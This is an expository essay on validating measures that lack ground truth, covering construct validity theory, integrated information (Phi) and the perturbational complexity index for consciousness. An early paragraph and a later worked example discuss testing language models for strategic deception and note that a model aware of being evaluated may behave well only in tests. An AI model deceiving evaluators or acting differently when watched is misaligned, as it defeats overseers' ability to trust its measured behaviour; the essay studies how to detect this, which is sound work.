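# Validating measurements of constructs that have no ground truth

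## What it means to measure something that cannot be checked directly

Validation means finding out whether a measurement procedure measures what its users think it measures. A home pregnancy test, which detects a hormone in urine, is straightforward to validate, though it takes a lot of work. A manufacturer can give the test to several thousand women, wait a few weeks for ultrasound scans, and count how often the test was wrong. The scans provide ground truth, which is the true status of each case, known independently of the test.

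A patient with severe brain damage may open her eyes but never speak or move on request. Her doctors want to know whether she is conscious, but no later event can confirm the answer. She may die without recovering. If she recovers and remembers nothing, she may have been conscious and forgotten it. A brain scan shows blood flow or electrical activity, from which doctors must infer whether she is experiencing anything. Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) reviewed the proposed tests in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* and found that many of the populations that most need a test do not yet have one.

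Researchers have met the same difficulty in quite different fields, including medicine. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) measures how complex the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is, and clinicians use it as a sign of consciousness. It is attractive because the patient doesn't need to say or do anything. But when an unresponsive patient has a high PCI, nobody can check afterwards whether she was conscious.

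A measure can also be tied to a theory of consciousness. Integrated information, written Phi, is a family of quantities that measure how much a system as a whole specifies beyond what its parts specify separately. It comes from neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of integrated information. Phi is much more closely tied to a theory than the perturbational complexity index (PCI) is, but much less closely tied to clinical practice, because nobody can compute it exactly for a whole human brain.

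AI evaluation is the most recent field to face this problem. Developers and outside evaluators test language models for strategic deception, which means trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. They also test for situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, and its ability to use that knowledge. A typical deception test puts the model in an invented task where a false statement would be to its advantage, and counts the false statements. Evaluators can see from the transcript that a statement was false, but they must still determine whether the model was trying to mislead or had got the fact wrong. Situational awareness makes this harder, because a model that can tell a test from real use (evaluation awareness) may behave well only in the test.

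### Constructs, criteria and error rates

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. A construct is a property that people infer from evidence rather than observe directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) applied the term to attributes such as anxiety or cheerfulness, which testers assume underlie a person's answers. Consciousness and deceptive intent also fit the definition. A measure is any procedure that assigns scores or categories to cases. A criterion is a second source of information about the same cases, which investigators accept as the standard for judging the measure. It may be nearly as good as ground truth, like an ultrasound scan for pregnancy, or only the best standard available, like a bedside examination for consciousness.

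Reliability is consistency. A procedure that gives different results when applied repeatedly to the same cases contains random error, and methodologists call it unreliable. Validity concerns whether the scores reflect the construct. Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, gives the example of hair length, which can be measured very reliably. A researcher who took it for a measure of intelligence would find a highly replicable difference between women and men and draw a false conclusion from it. The terms are not fully settled. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, a guide for political scientists, found 37 different adjectives that scholars had attached to "validity". They also report that scholars disagree about whether noisy scores can be valid if they are correct on average. Construct validity, the type that matters when ground truth is missing, is the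 degree to which a measure's results reflect the construct its users say it measures.

When ground truth exists, investigators can quantify a measure's errors. Suppose a laboratory measures hormone levels in 200 women and later learns from scans that 100 of them were pregnant.

| Hormone level | Pregnant | Not pregnant |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 5 |
| Medium | 30 | 20 |
| Low | 10 | 75 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

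Sensitivity is the share of cases that a test detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears. If the laboratory counts only a high level as positive, it detects 60 of the 100 pregnancies and clears 95 of the other 100 women, so sensitivity is 60% and specificity is 95%. If it also counts a medium level as positive, sensitivity rises to 90% and specificity falls to 75%.

Every cut-off trades one kind of error against the other, so researchers often report a figure that does not depend on the cut-off. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a test scores a random true case above a random non-case, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. Pairing each pregnant woman in the table with each woman who is not pregnant gives 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs. The pregnant woman has the higher level in 60 × 95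 + 30 × 75 = 7,950 pairs, and the two tie in 60 × 5 + 30 × 20 + 10 × 75 = 1,650. The AUROC is therefore (7,950 + 825) / 10,000, or about 0.88.

All of these figures depend on sorting the women into the table's two columns, pregnant and not pregnant, without looking at the hormone level. Nobody can sort unresponsive patients into conscious and unconscious with certainty. If a doctor sorts them by bedside examination, the same arithmetic measures only how well the test agrees with the examination. A test that was better than the examination would then look worse than it is, because whenever it correctly identified a conscious patient whom the examination had missed, the result would count as a false alarm.

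### Validation when no criterion is good enough

Cronbach and Meehl wrote for psychologists who had roughly this problem of measuring something they could not check directly. Psychologists usually validated a test by correlating it with a criterion, and Cronbach and Meehl accepted this for some purposes. An employer who wants productive workers can check whether scores on a block-moving task predict output, and need not ask what the task measures. The practice becomes a problem when a tester wants to say what a score measures.

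Cronbach and Meehl give the example of "compulsive rigidity". A psychologist suspects that patients who count the dots in a certain test figure are rigid, and uses psychiatrists' ratings of rigidity as the criterion. One patient does not count the dots, yet his psychiatrist has rated him rigid. The psychiatrist explains that the man was rather easy-going but did lean over to straighten a desk blotter, and that this decided the rating. Dot-counting seems as good or as poor a sample of rigidity as straightening a blotter, so calling the rating the criterion and dot-counting the test is only a habit of speech. If the criterion must itself be validated against another criterion, the search for a standard never ends. In Cronbach and Meehl's view, construct validation is the only way to avoid this regress when investigators accept no criterion as entirely adequate.

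They replaced the missing criterion with theory. A nomological network is the system of laws in which a construct occurs. These laws, which may be statistical, connect observable quantities with one another, constructs with observables, or constructs with other constructs. At least some of them must involve observables, because otherwise no observation could count against the construct. An investigator adds to the network the hypothesis that the test measures the construct, derives predictions from the whole, and checks whether they hold.

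Suppose that scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety or, just as plausibly, academic ambition. Further studies find that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and that patients with an anxiety diagnosis score higher than depressed patients, who in turn score higher than people without a diagnosis. X has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Together these results support X as a measure of anxiety, though none of them is itself the criterion, because a theory of anxiety predicts the correlations that were found and does not predict the ones that were absent.

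Such a procedure can make a measure more reliable than the standard it was first checked against. People first judged temperature by touch, and they accepted mercury thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with touch. Observers then found that they agreed with one another about the readings and that melting points were more consistent when measured by thermometer than by hand. Eventually, kinetic theory explained why mercury expands. People now trust a thermometer over their sense of touch. Cronbach and Meehl describe this as lifting ourselves by our bootstraps, "but in a legitimate and fruitful way". It is the most encouraging precedent that a defender of PCI could cite, but the comparison is generous. Early thermometry had melting points and gas pressures that anyone could reproduce without a theory of heat, and it is far from obvious that consciousness research has anything as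 stable.

When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl allow for three explanations. The test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may not have tested the prediction properly. For example, a researcher might expect low PCI in deep sleep but record a high value in one sleeper. PCI may not track consciousness, the theory linking consciousness to complex brain responses may be wrong, or the sleeper may have been dreaming when the pulse arrived.

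A researcher cannot tell from the failed prediction alone whether the test, the theory or the experiment is at fault. Cronbach and Meehl call the choice a gamble, which should depend on how much independent support the test and the theory already have. A researcher who blames the experiment needs to run an adequate one. One who revises the test or the theory needs new data, because otherwise a revised theory has merely been trimmed to fit the first sample. Cronbach and Meehl are stricter about tests used in practice, where they put the burden of proof on the test. A developer may privately conclude that a clash between test and theory is "so much the worse for the theory", but "this way lies delusion" unless better theory and more research follow.

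They expected validation to show how valid a test is, sometimes only within rough bounds. Suppose a theory defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a test meant to measure creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance (the part of the spread in scores that is not random error) has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does draw on creativity, then 0.60² = 36% is a tentative lower bound on the share due to creativity, which would put that share between 36% and 84%. This interval is wide, but it is more informative than simply concluding that the test "is valid".

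### Validity as a causal relation

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) give a much shorter rival account in *The Concept of Validity*. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the measurement outcomes. Their account has no further requirements, such as a network of laws.

In the doctoral dissertation *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom argues that psychology has no nomological networks good enough to single out a construct, only "nomological sketchwork". If intelligence is whatever goes with greater general knowledge and less criminal behaviour, many other things also fit the description. Predicted and observed correlations could also match even if the attribute did not exist, and Borsboom cannot see how a test could measure something that does not exist.

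On this view, a score can correlate with an attribute without measuring it, because measurement requires that differences in the attribute produce differences in the score. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning may correlate perfectly, since both depend on the strength and distance of the same discharge. Someone who records the thunder can learn about the lightning but is not measuring it, because differences in the lightning's brightness do not produce the differences in loudness. Similarly, height and weight correlate at about 0.80, but bathroom scales do not measure height. This view also implies that validity does not come in degrees, because the attribute either produces differences in the scores or does not. How precisely it does so is a separate question of reliability.

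In practice, the two accounts require different work from a validator. Cronbach and Meehl ask for an explicit theory, predictions that are as diverse as possible, and an honest record of those that failed. For Borsboom and colleagues, relations with other attributes are largely irrelevant, and the validator should study how the attribute affects the score. This demand is hard to meet for PCI. Being conscious may make the brain's response to the pulse complex, or some state of the brain may produce both consciousness and complex responses. In the second case, PCI could still be good evidence of consciousness, which might be enough for a doctor. But it would be good evidence only as long as the common cause operates in the same way, so one would have to know something about that cause before trusting the index in a very different brain.

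The causal account defines validity but does not explain how to establish it, a weakness Borsboom largely concedes. Borsboom separates validity, a property of the test, from validation, the activity of finding out whether the test has that property, and admits that a claim of validity is difficult to prove or refute. The validator is therefore likely to gather much of the evidence that Cronbach and Meehl recommended, but with a clearer idea of what it is evidence for. The account also requires that the attribute exist, which is more contentious for some constructs than for others. Few people doubt that some patients are conscious and others are not, but it is disputed whether a language model has anything that deserves to be called deceptive intent. If it does not, then on this account no test for deceptive intent in the model can be valid, however well its scores predict behaviour.

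*Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* argues for moving from nomological networks to pragmatic theories. *Rethinking psychological measurement*, by Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues, keeps the causal account of validity but applies validity only to measurement. Current testing guidelines also apply it to interpretations of scores that have nothing to do with measurement.

Those guidelines owe much to the psychologist Samuel Messick. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) argues that validity is a property of the meaning people give to scores and the actions they base on them, not of the test itself, and that the consequences of those actions are part of the evidence. Borsboom replies with the example of a test that has one question, "write down a number between 70 and 130". Strong evidence supports the interpretation that its scores measure no psychological attribute,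 so a worthless test can have a valid interpretation.

The reply is fair about the word "valid", but how a measurement is used still matters in practice. A doctor might take the same low PCI as grounds for a second examination or for withdrawing treatment. The evidence that would justify the examination falls far short of justifying the withdrawal of treatment.

Messick also names two ways scores go wrong, and both apply well outside psychology. Construct underrepresentation means the test leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means something other than the construct affects the scores, as when slow readers lose marks on a history exam. A deception test could easily have both problems. It might include only outright lies and miss misleading half-truths, and its scores might depend partly on whether the model understood a long and complicated scenario.

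### From a vague concept to a score

Separating the steps that lead from a word to a number makes several of these disputes easier to place. Adcock and Collier distinguish four levels. The background concept is the full range of meanings people associate with a term. The systematized concept is the specific formulation a researcher adopts, usually with an explicit definition. The third level is the indicators, which are the procedures for scoring or classifying cases, and the fourth is the scores themselves. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply a variant of this chain to generative AI, with "measurement instruments" at the third level. Their worked example is text that demeans social groups, but deception illustrates the steps equally well.

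As a background concept, deception covers lies, misleading truths, strategic silence, poker bluffs, flattery, and perhaps a moth's camouflage. The definition given earlier, trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome, is a systematized concept. It includes true statements chosen to mislead, but excludes honest mistakes and probably the moth's camouflage. Someone who does not believe that language models try to do anything might prefer a definition based only on behaviour. No experiment will settle which definition is better, because the disagreement is about what to measure.

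Wallach and colleagues require a systematized concept to specify which observable things the concept causes or consists in, so a one-line definition is not enough. For deception, a researcher might list three: the model asserted something false, it had the correct information, and it stopped making the assertion once the incentive to mislead was gone. These observations have to substitute for observing directly that the model was trying to deceive, and a critic may reasonably deny that they do.

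The instrument consists of the scenarios, the instructions to the graders (who may be people or another AI model), and the rule for combining their verdicts. Running it produces a score, such as deception in 14 of 100 runs. Interpreting that score requires examining the grading, the scenarios, and the definition of deception. The graders may have marked honest errors as lies, which is a fault in the instrument. The scenarios may all concern a model's reports of its own work, in which case the score doesn't show how the model would behave in a negotiation. A second laboratory with a wider definition of deception might report 40 for the same model without contradicting the first.

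Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks (standard sets of test items) for stereotyping, define a stereotype only in general terms and leave paid annotators to decide for themselves, for instance, whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The ranking on BBQ-accuracy, a measure of social bias, was more similar to the rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. As the thunder example shows, such a correlation cannot prove what BBQ-accuracy measures, but it gives reason to doubt that it measures bias. BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report in recent commercial model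 releases.

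## Deriving a measure from a theory of consciousness

The developers of integrated information theory (IIT) started from claims about what every experience is like, asked what a physical system would need to support such experiences, and wrote formulas for how fully a system meets those requirements. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) gives the current version of the theory, which measures this with a quantity called Phi. Researchers usually start instead with something they can record, such as brain waves, and then ask whether it tracks consciousness.

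This approach is attractive for a construct without ground truth because, if the starting claims were certain and each step followed from the one before, there would be much less need to test Phi on known cases. The need for such tests therefore depends on how many of the steps follow.

### From experience to physical requirements

The theory's "zeroth" axiom is that experience exists. Five more axioms describe properties that Albantakis and colleagues take to be true of every conceivable experience. Their example is waking up in a white room. The experience exists for the person who wakes, and it is this specific experience. The person does not experience its left side separately from its right. The experience includes the bed but not the wall behind the person's head, and it has parts, such as the bed and the body, that are related to one another. Albantakis and colleagues exclude a property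 if anyone can conceive of an experience without it, which rules out a sense of self and the flow of time.

Each axiom then becomes a postulate, a requirement on a physical system. According to the theory, to exist physically is to have causes and effects.

| Every experience is | So the system must | Step in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic (exists for itself) | Have causes and effects within itself | Treat everything outside the system as background |
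| Specific | Pick out one cause state and one effect state | Find the states with the most intrinsic information |
| Unitary | Do so as a whole | Cut the system and measure the loss |
| Definite | Do so as one particular set of units | Keep the set with the largest loss |
| Structured | Contain subsets with causes and effects of their own | Add up the contributions of the subsets |

The move from the first column to the second is an "inference to a good explanation", as Albantakis and colleagues call it, not a deduction. It rests on further assumptions, including that one should start from the smallest units that can affect one another. The axioms are also open to question. Much of the calculation depends on exclusion (the "definite" row). In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), who are broadly sympathetic to the theory, find this axiom a reasonable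 assumption but note that it is arguably not obvious from introspection.

### From requirements to a number

IIT represents a system as a set of units that each have a finite number of states and update in discrete steps. The calculation starts from a table of transition probabilities. An investigator would fill it in by setting the system to each possible state in turn and recording how likely each state was to follow. The table therefore covers states the system might never enter by itself.

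The investigator then works out how strongly the current state specifies the next one. For each possible next state, let p be its probability given the current state, and q its average probability over all possible current states. The intrinsic information is p × log₂(p/q). For example, if a single unit has an average probability of 0.5 of being on next, then "on" scores 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1 when the current state makes it certain, and 0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.5), or about 0.44, when the current state makes it 75% likely. The investigator keeps the next state with the highest score and finds the most strongly specified previous state in a similar way.

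To test whether the system does this as a whole, the investigator cuts it by dividing the units into parts and replacing the signals that cross the division with random noise, then recomputes the probabilities. The same formula gives the loss, with the probability after the cut in place of q. The investigator tries every possible division and keeps the one that causes the smallest loss relative to the largest loss such a cut could cause. The "system phi" is the loss from that division on the cause side or the effect side, whichever is smaller. A network whose signals run in only one direction has a system phi of zero, because at least one cut causes no loss.

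Many overlapping sets of units can have a positive system phi. In one three-unit example, a pair of units scores 0.17, all three together score 0.13, and one member of the pair alone scores 0.04. The exclusion postulate allows only the pair to be conscious, because it has the highest score. The investigator must also repeat the search for every "grain", meaning every way of describing the system's units (such as neurons or groups of neurons) and time steps (such as milliseconds or seconds), and keep the grain with the highest score.

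The last step is to calculate Phi. Within the selected set of units, each subset may specify a cause and an effect of its own, which the theory calls a distinction, and distinctions that overlap form relations. Each distinction and relation has its own phi value, and Phi is the sum of these values. IIT identifies the structure of distinctions and relations with the quality of an experience and Phi with its quantity. Phi can differ greatly between systems of the same size. In the 2022 preprint of their paper, Albantakis and colleagues report a Phi of 7.65 for a ring of six units, each copying its neighbour, and a Phi of 6,747 for a six-unit network with varied cross-connections.

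Earlier versions used other formulas. IIT 2.0 compared the whole system with its parts by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ. IIT 3.0, from 2014, used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. IIT 3.0 had no explicit relations, and its Phi counted only the distinctions that the weakest cut affected. Between the preprint and the published version of IIT 4.0, the theory's developers changed how they treat units outside the system, and the score of the single unit in the example above fell from 0.06 to 0.04. They are still refining the definition, as *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* describes.

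Albantakis and colleagues defend the newest formula as the only one with three properties that match the postulates: causality, specificity and intrinsicality. This gives it a stronger justification than earlier versions had. But readers have no reason to accept the formula unless they are convinced that a measure of consciousness needs exactly those properties.

### A calculation on two units

Whole-minus-sum integrated information (Mediano, Seth and Barrett, 2018, *Measuring Integrated Information*) is a simpler measure than the one in IIT 4.0, and it shows how a whole can be compared with its parts and how that comparison can go wrong. It is the mutual information between the whole system's earlier and later states, minus the sum of the same quantity for each part. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one state reduces uncertainty about another. A system of two units,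 A and B, can be divided in only one way, so there is no need to search through possible divisions.

Suppose that A and B are each 0 or 1, that all four joint states are equally likely, and that the units copy each other at every step. The earlier joint state determines the later one, so the whole carries 2 bits. A's later state copies B's earlier state and gives no information about A's own past, so A alone carries 0 bits, and so does B. The result is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If each unit copies itself instead, the whole still carries 2 bits, but each part carries 1, so the result is 2 − 2 = 0, which seems right for two units that don't interact.

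The formula goes wrong when two self-copying units are always equal. The only joint states are then 00 and 11, each half of the time, so the whole carries 1 bit. Each part carries that same bit, so the formula subtracts it twice and gives 1 − 2 = −1 bit.

A negative amount of integration is hard to interpret. Mediano and colleagues suggest reading the measure as net synergy. A positive value then means that the whole predicts its future better than the parts do, but a zero or negative value does not mean that synergy is absent, because redundancy (information the parts share) may be masking it. This reading explains the negative values, but a measure that cannot distinguish absent integration from masked integration is not much use as an index of consciousness.

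The last two cases have the same wiring and differ only in their statistics. IIT's own procedure would set the pair to each of its four states equally often and give 0 in both cases. Nobody can do that to a brain, so researchers working with recordings use the states that happen to occur. As Mediano and colleagues point out, the result then describes the system's dynamics rather than its mechanism.

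One proposed repair, called stochastic interaction, adds back the information that the parts share at a single moment. For the two equal units this gives −1 + 1 = 0. But suppose that a new coin toss at each step sets the state of two unconnected units, so that both always have the same value. Past states don't help predict the next state of either the whole or the parts, so whole-minus-sum is 0. The units still share 1 bit at every moment, so stochastic interaction gives 1 bit of integration.

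### Rival formulas and their disagreements

Many other repairs are possible. *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (Tegmark, 2016) classifies the options by how they split the system (5 ways), which probability distributions they compare (12) and how they measure the difference between them (7). Only a handful of the 420 combinations meet a short list of desirable mathematical properties. The list is sensible, but it is based on mathematical taste and practical need, not on observations of conscious beings.

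Mediano and colleagues compared six measures in simulated networks, where each unit's next value was a weighted sum of all the units' current values plus random noise. They divided each network into equal halves for every measure, so that differences in the results would come from the formulas and not from how the network was divided. The simplest network had two units, each influencing itself and the other with a weight of 0.4. They gradually made the noise in the two units more alike, which makes the units behave more similarly without increasing their influence on each other.

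| Measure | What it computes | Result as the noise becomes more alike |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum | Predictive information lost by splitting the system | Falls and becomes negative |
| Stochastic interaction | Uncertainty gained by splitting the system | Rises without limit |
| Integrated synergy | Predictive information available only from the parts together | Falls to zero |
| Decoder-based | Accuracy lost when decoding the past while ignoring links between parts | Falls to zero |
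| Geometric | Distance to the nearest system with the links cut | Does not change |
| Causal density | Average flow of information between pairs of parts | Falls to zero |

All six are supposed to capture much the same thing, yet on the smallest possible network they move in different directions.

The six measures agreed more when used to rank six networks of eight units each. Four put a one-way ring first and the other two put it second, while all six put the fully connected network last. But the small-world index, a common measure of how complex a network's wiring is, puts the one-way ring last, which makes this agreement less reassuring. The ranking also depended on the overall strength of the connections. With weaker connections, whole-minus-sum favoured two networks that earlier researchers had designed to score highly on it.

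Mediano and colleagues recommend integrated synergy, the decoder-based measure and causal density because, in most of the simulations, these behaved as if they reflected both integration and the independence of the parts. That is a reasonable standard for a measure of complexity, but meeting it does not show that any of the three tracks consciousness. If a researcher found that one of them dropped under anaesthesia, the result would be evidence about that formula and would reveal very little about the other five.

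### Whether Phi has a value for a brain

Barrett and Mediano (2019) argue in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* that most physical systems have no true Phi for these stand-ins to approximate. They raise three objections to Phi as defined in IIT 3.0.

One objection concerned the earth mover's distance, which requires a distance between any two states of the system. For units with more than two states, several distances are reasonable, and the theory gave no basis for choosing among them. IIT 4.0 addresses this objection with a new formula that doesn't use distances between states.

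The other two complaints still apply, and Barrett and colleagues repeat them against IIT 4.0. The calculation treats all states of the system as equally likely. This makes no sense for a continuous quantity with no exact upper or lower limit, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane. One can divide the voltage into a finite number of bands, but nobody has shown that the result stays finite as the bands become narrower.

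The calculation also requires a system without memory, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. Barrett and Mediano give the example of a quantity that goes up or down by 1 at random at every step, while an observer records only whether it is above some threshold. When it is above, the probability that it will still be above at the next step depends on how far above it is, which the observer does not record. Calculating that probability would require assuming a distribution over the hidden values, and no uniform distribution exists because their range is unlimited. Brain recordings have memory at many levels, from the scalp down to single ion channels. Since Phi requires a maximum over all grains, a single grain with memory is enough to leave it undefined.

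IIT's defenders have answered only part of this. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) provides a framework for computing the integrated information of systems with coarse-grained units, and so for finding the right grain. This is real progress, because earlier work had mostly called for this step without showing how to do it. The framework should help most if nature has a bottom level of discrete units without memory, an assumption the critics reject. Albantakis and colleagues themselves say in their preprint that IIT may turn out to be wrong if discrete, finite units are incompatible with current physics.

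Even if these problems were solved, nobody could carry out the calculation for a brain. Ten units can be divided into parts in more than 115,000 ways, even ignoring the direction of each cut. Six units allow up to 63 distinctions and about 9 × 10¹⁸ relations among them. Albantakis and colleagues have found a shortcut for summing the relations, but the calculation also requires a table of transition probabilities. To complete the table, an investigator would have to put the system into every one of its joint states, and 300 on-off units have more joint states than there are atoms in the observable universe. According to Albantakis and colleagues, a full analysis is possible only for idealised systems of a few units.

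Researchers therefore use substitutes. Arsiwalla and Verschure (2018), in *Measuring the Complexity of Consciousness*, describe a calculation on a map of the human brain's wiring with 998 nodes and about 28,000 connections. The real wiring scored higher than a random rewiring. To be feasible, the calculation assumed linear dynamics and used the cut that loses the most information instead of the weakest cut. Both changes affect what the score means. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is a different kind of practical substitute that involves no search for cuts.

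Researchers have used one measure to classify people as conscious or unconscious. Albantakis and colleagues call it "a crude approximation" of Phi, but Barrett and colleagues object to the word "approximation". Newton's theory gives an approximation to a rocket's path because Einstein's theory gives a more accurate path and physicists can calculate how far apart the two can be. If Phi has no value for a brain, no measure can approximate it. Barrett and colleagues prefer "proxy", as when economists use national output as a rough guide to living standards. They estimate that existing proxies reflect at most two of the theory's six axioms. The objection seems correct, and it matters for validation because the success of an approximation would be evidence for Phi, while a proxy may succeed for reasons unrelated to Phi.

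### The adversarial test

IIT also makes claims about the brain that researchers can test without computing Phi. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium tested IIT against global neuronal workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. IIT's proponents expect the conscious network to lie mainly towards the back. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) had set out the plan in advance in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Proponents of both theories agreed to the predictions and the criteria for passing, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

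*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 256 participants. They looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds while watching for occasional targets. The researchers measured changes in brain blood flow in 120 participants and magnetic fields outside the heads of another 102. The remaining 34 were patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

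The teams first asked where the brain held information about the image. Using data from electrodes at the back of the brain, a classifier could tell faces from objects more than 95% of the time, compared with about 70% using prefrontal electrodes. Classifiers could also tell which way a face was turned from activity at the back of the brain but, in the electrode and blood-flow data, not from activity at the front. Adding prefrontal data did not improve the classifiers. IIT passed this test, but its proponents had said beforehand that the prediction was not critical, because the theory is about information that exists for the system itself, not what an outside observer can decode.

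They then looked at how long the activity lasted. IIT predicts that the back of the brain maintains the content for as long as the person sees the image. Of the 657 electrodes there, activity at 25 lasted as long as the image did, and information about whether the image was a face or an object persisted. Contrary to the prediction, information about a face's direction faded after half a second. The workspace theory did worse on this point. It predicts a burst of prefrontal activity when the image appears and another when it disappears, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern.

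IIT failed most clearly on the last prediction. Its proponents expected sustained, high-frequency synchronisation between early visual areas and the areas that respond selectively to faces or objects. The researchers found only brief synchronisation at low frequencies, mostly explained by the brain's immediate response to the image. Using a second method, which tracks the strength of the signals rather than their timing, they found connections at higher frequencies, but these were brief too. They also found the links to the prefrontal cortex that the workspace theory predicts, which they had not found with the planned method. The electrode evidence against IIT is rather weak, since the second analysis had suitable electrodes in only four patients for each type of image. The magnetic recordings came from many more people and did not show the predicted pattern either.

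The failed synchronisation prediction counts mainly against IIT's proponents' account of how the brain implements the theory, rather than against Phi. The prediction came from general theoretical and anatomical considerations and the assumption that high-frequency activity reflects the firing of neurons, not from computing Phi for the visual cortex. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, the fault might lie in the theory, in the link between the theory and synchronisation, or in the recordings. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test directly, and that a theorist could change the proposed location in the brain and keep the mathematics. However, IIT's proponents agreed in advance that the prediction was critical, so they cannot dismiss the failure.

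The experiment's design also makes its results hard to apply to Phi, which is supposed to measure how much consciousness there is. All the participants were awake and saw the images clearly, and the experiment varied what they were conscious of and for how long.

In 2026, *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argued that the more important lesson concerns the measurements, and that some other theories share the failed prefrontal prediction. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* makes the consortium's combined magnetic and electrical recordings public, so researchers can try other analyses.

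### What would validate Phi

One can accept most of IIT and still doubt that Phi measures the amount of consciousness. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a grid of inactive logic gates would have an arbitrarily high Phi if it were large enough. Barrett and colleagues reply in IIT's defense that such a grid would have only a minimal experience, of empty space in which nothing ever changes. They suggest describing consciousness by several quantities, including how much its contents vary over time. This makes the grid much less of a problem for IIT, but it gives up the idea that a higher Phi means more consciousness. They conclude that it is unclear which aspect of experience Phi captures.

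Other people accept much less of the theory. Barrett and colleagues distinguish strong IIT, the claim that consciousness is identical to the theory's quantities in every physical system, from weak IIT, the search for measurable correlates of consciousness in particular experiments. PCI's results fit both versions equally well, so they cannot show that the strong version's formula is correct.

Some of IIT's predictions are more distinctive. The theory distinguishes a unit that is merely off from one that has been disabled and can't switch on. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this in their preprint with a network of five units. Its Phi is 10.79 with three of the units on, and somewhat higher when one of those three is off. If that unit is disabled instead, Phi drops to 3.31, although the pattern of activity is the same. IIT therefore implies that disabling neurons that were already silent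 could change a person's experience, whereas a theory that considers only activity would predict no change. Finding this change would be strong evidence for IIT's emphasis on causal structure, but it wouldn't single out Phi, because many other formulas based on causal structure would also give a different value.

To validate Phi itself, researchers would need a definition that gives one value for a real nervous system and a way to estimate that value with a known margin of error. They would also need pairs of states that Phi and rival measures rank differently by level of consciousness, with good independent evidence of which state is more conscious. If Phi repeatedly ranked the states correctly where PCI, causal density and older versions of Phi ranked them incorrectly, that would be evidence for this formula in particular. No one can run this comparison yet because Phi has no agreed value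 for any real brain.

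## Anchoring cases and the perturbational complexity index

Unlike Phi, the perturbational complexity index (PCI) can be measured in almost any living brain that responds to a magnetic pulse, so researchers can test it on people whose state is hardly in doubt. Someone who is awake and talking to the experimenter is conscious, and someone who wakes from deep sleep with nothing to report was probably unconscious a minute earlier.

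Anchoring cases are people whose state of consciousness researchers accept on other grounds and use to test or calibrate a measure. Melting ice was once used in the same way to calibrate thermometers. If PCI is high in every conscious case and low in every unconscious one, a doctor has some reason to take a high score as evidence of consciousness in a patient whose state is unknown. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the patient resembles the anchoring cases, and a brain after a major haemorrhage is not much like a healthy volunteer's.

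### From a magnetic pulse to a number

Casali and colleagues (2013) introduced PCI in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. They started from the idea, which integrated information theory shares, that the areas of a conscious brain affect one another but do different things. A disturbance in one area of such a brain should spread widely and take a different form in each place it reaches.

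The disturbance comes from transcranial magnetic stimulation. An operator holds a coil against the head and sends a current through it for a few hundred microseconds, which induces an electric field in a small area of the cortex. Electrodes on the scalp record the response as an electroencephalogram (EEG). A single response is too faint to separate from the brain's other activity, so researchers typically need to average more than 100, according to *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, an expert review by Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026). Casali and colleagues used 60 electrodes and roughly 150 to 250 pulses per session. The coil also makes a clicking sound, which the brain responds to. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020) repeated the procedure in Moscow for *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* and played noise through earplugs to keep that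 response out of the recordings.

Each electrode picks up a blurred mixture of signals from many parts of the cortex. Researchers partly undo the blurring by using a model of the head to estimate which places, or sources, produced the voltages. Many patterns of current could produce the same voltages, so the software selects one with little total current.

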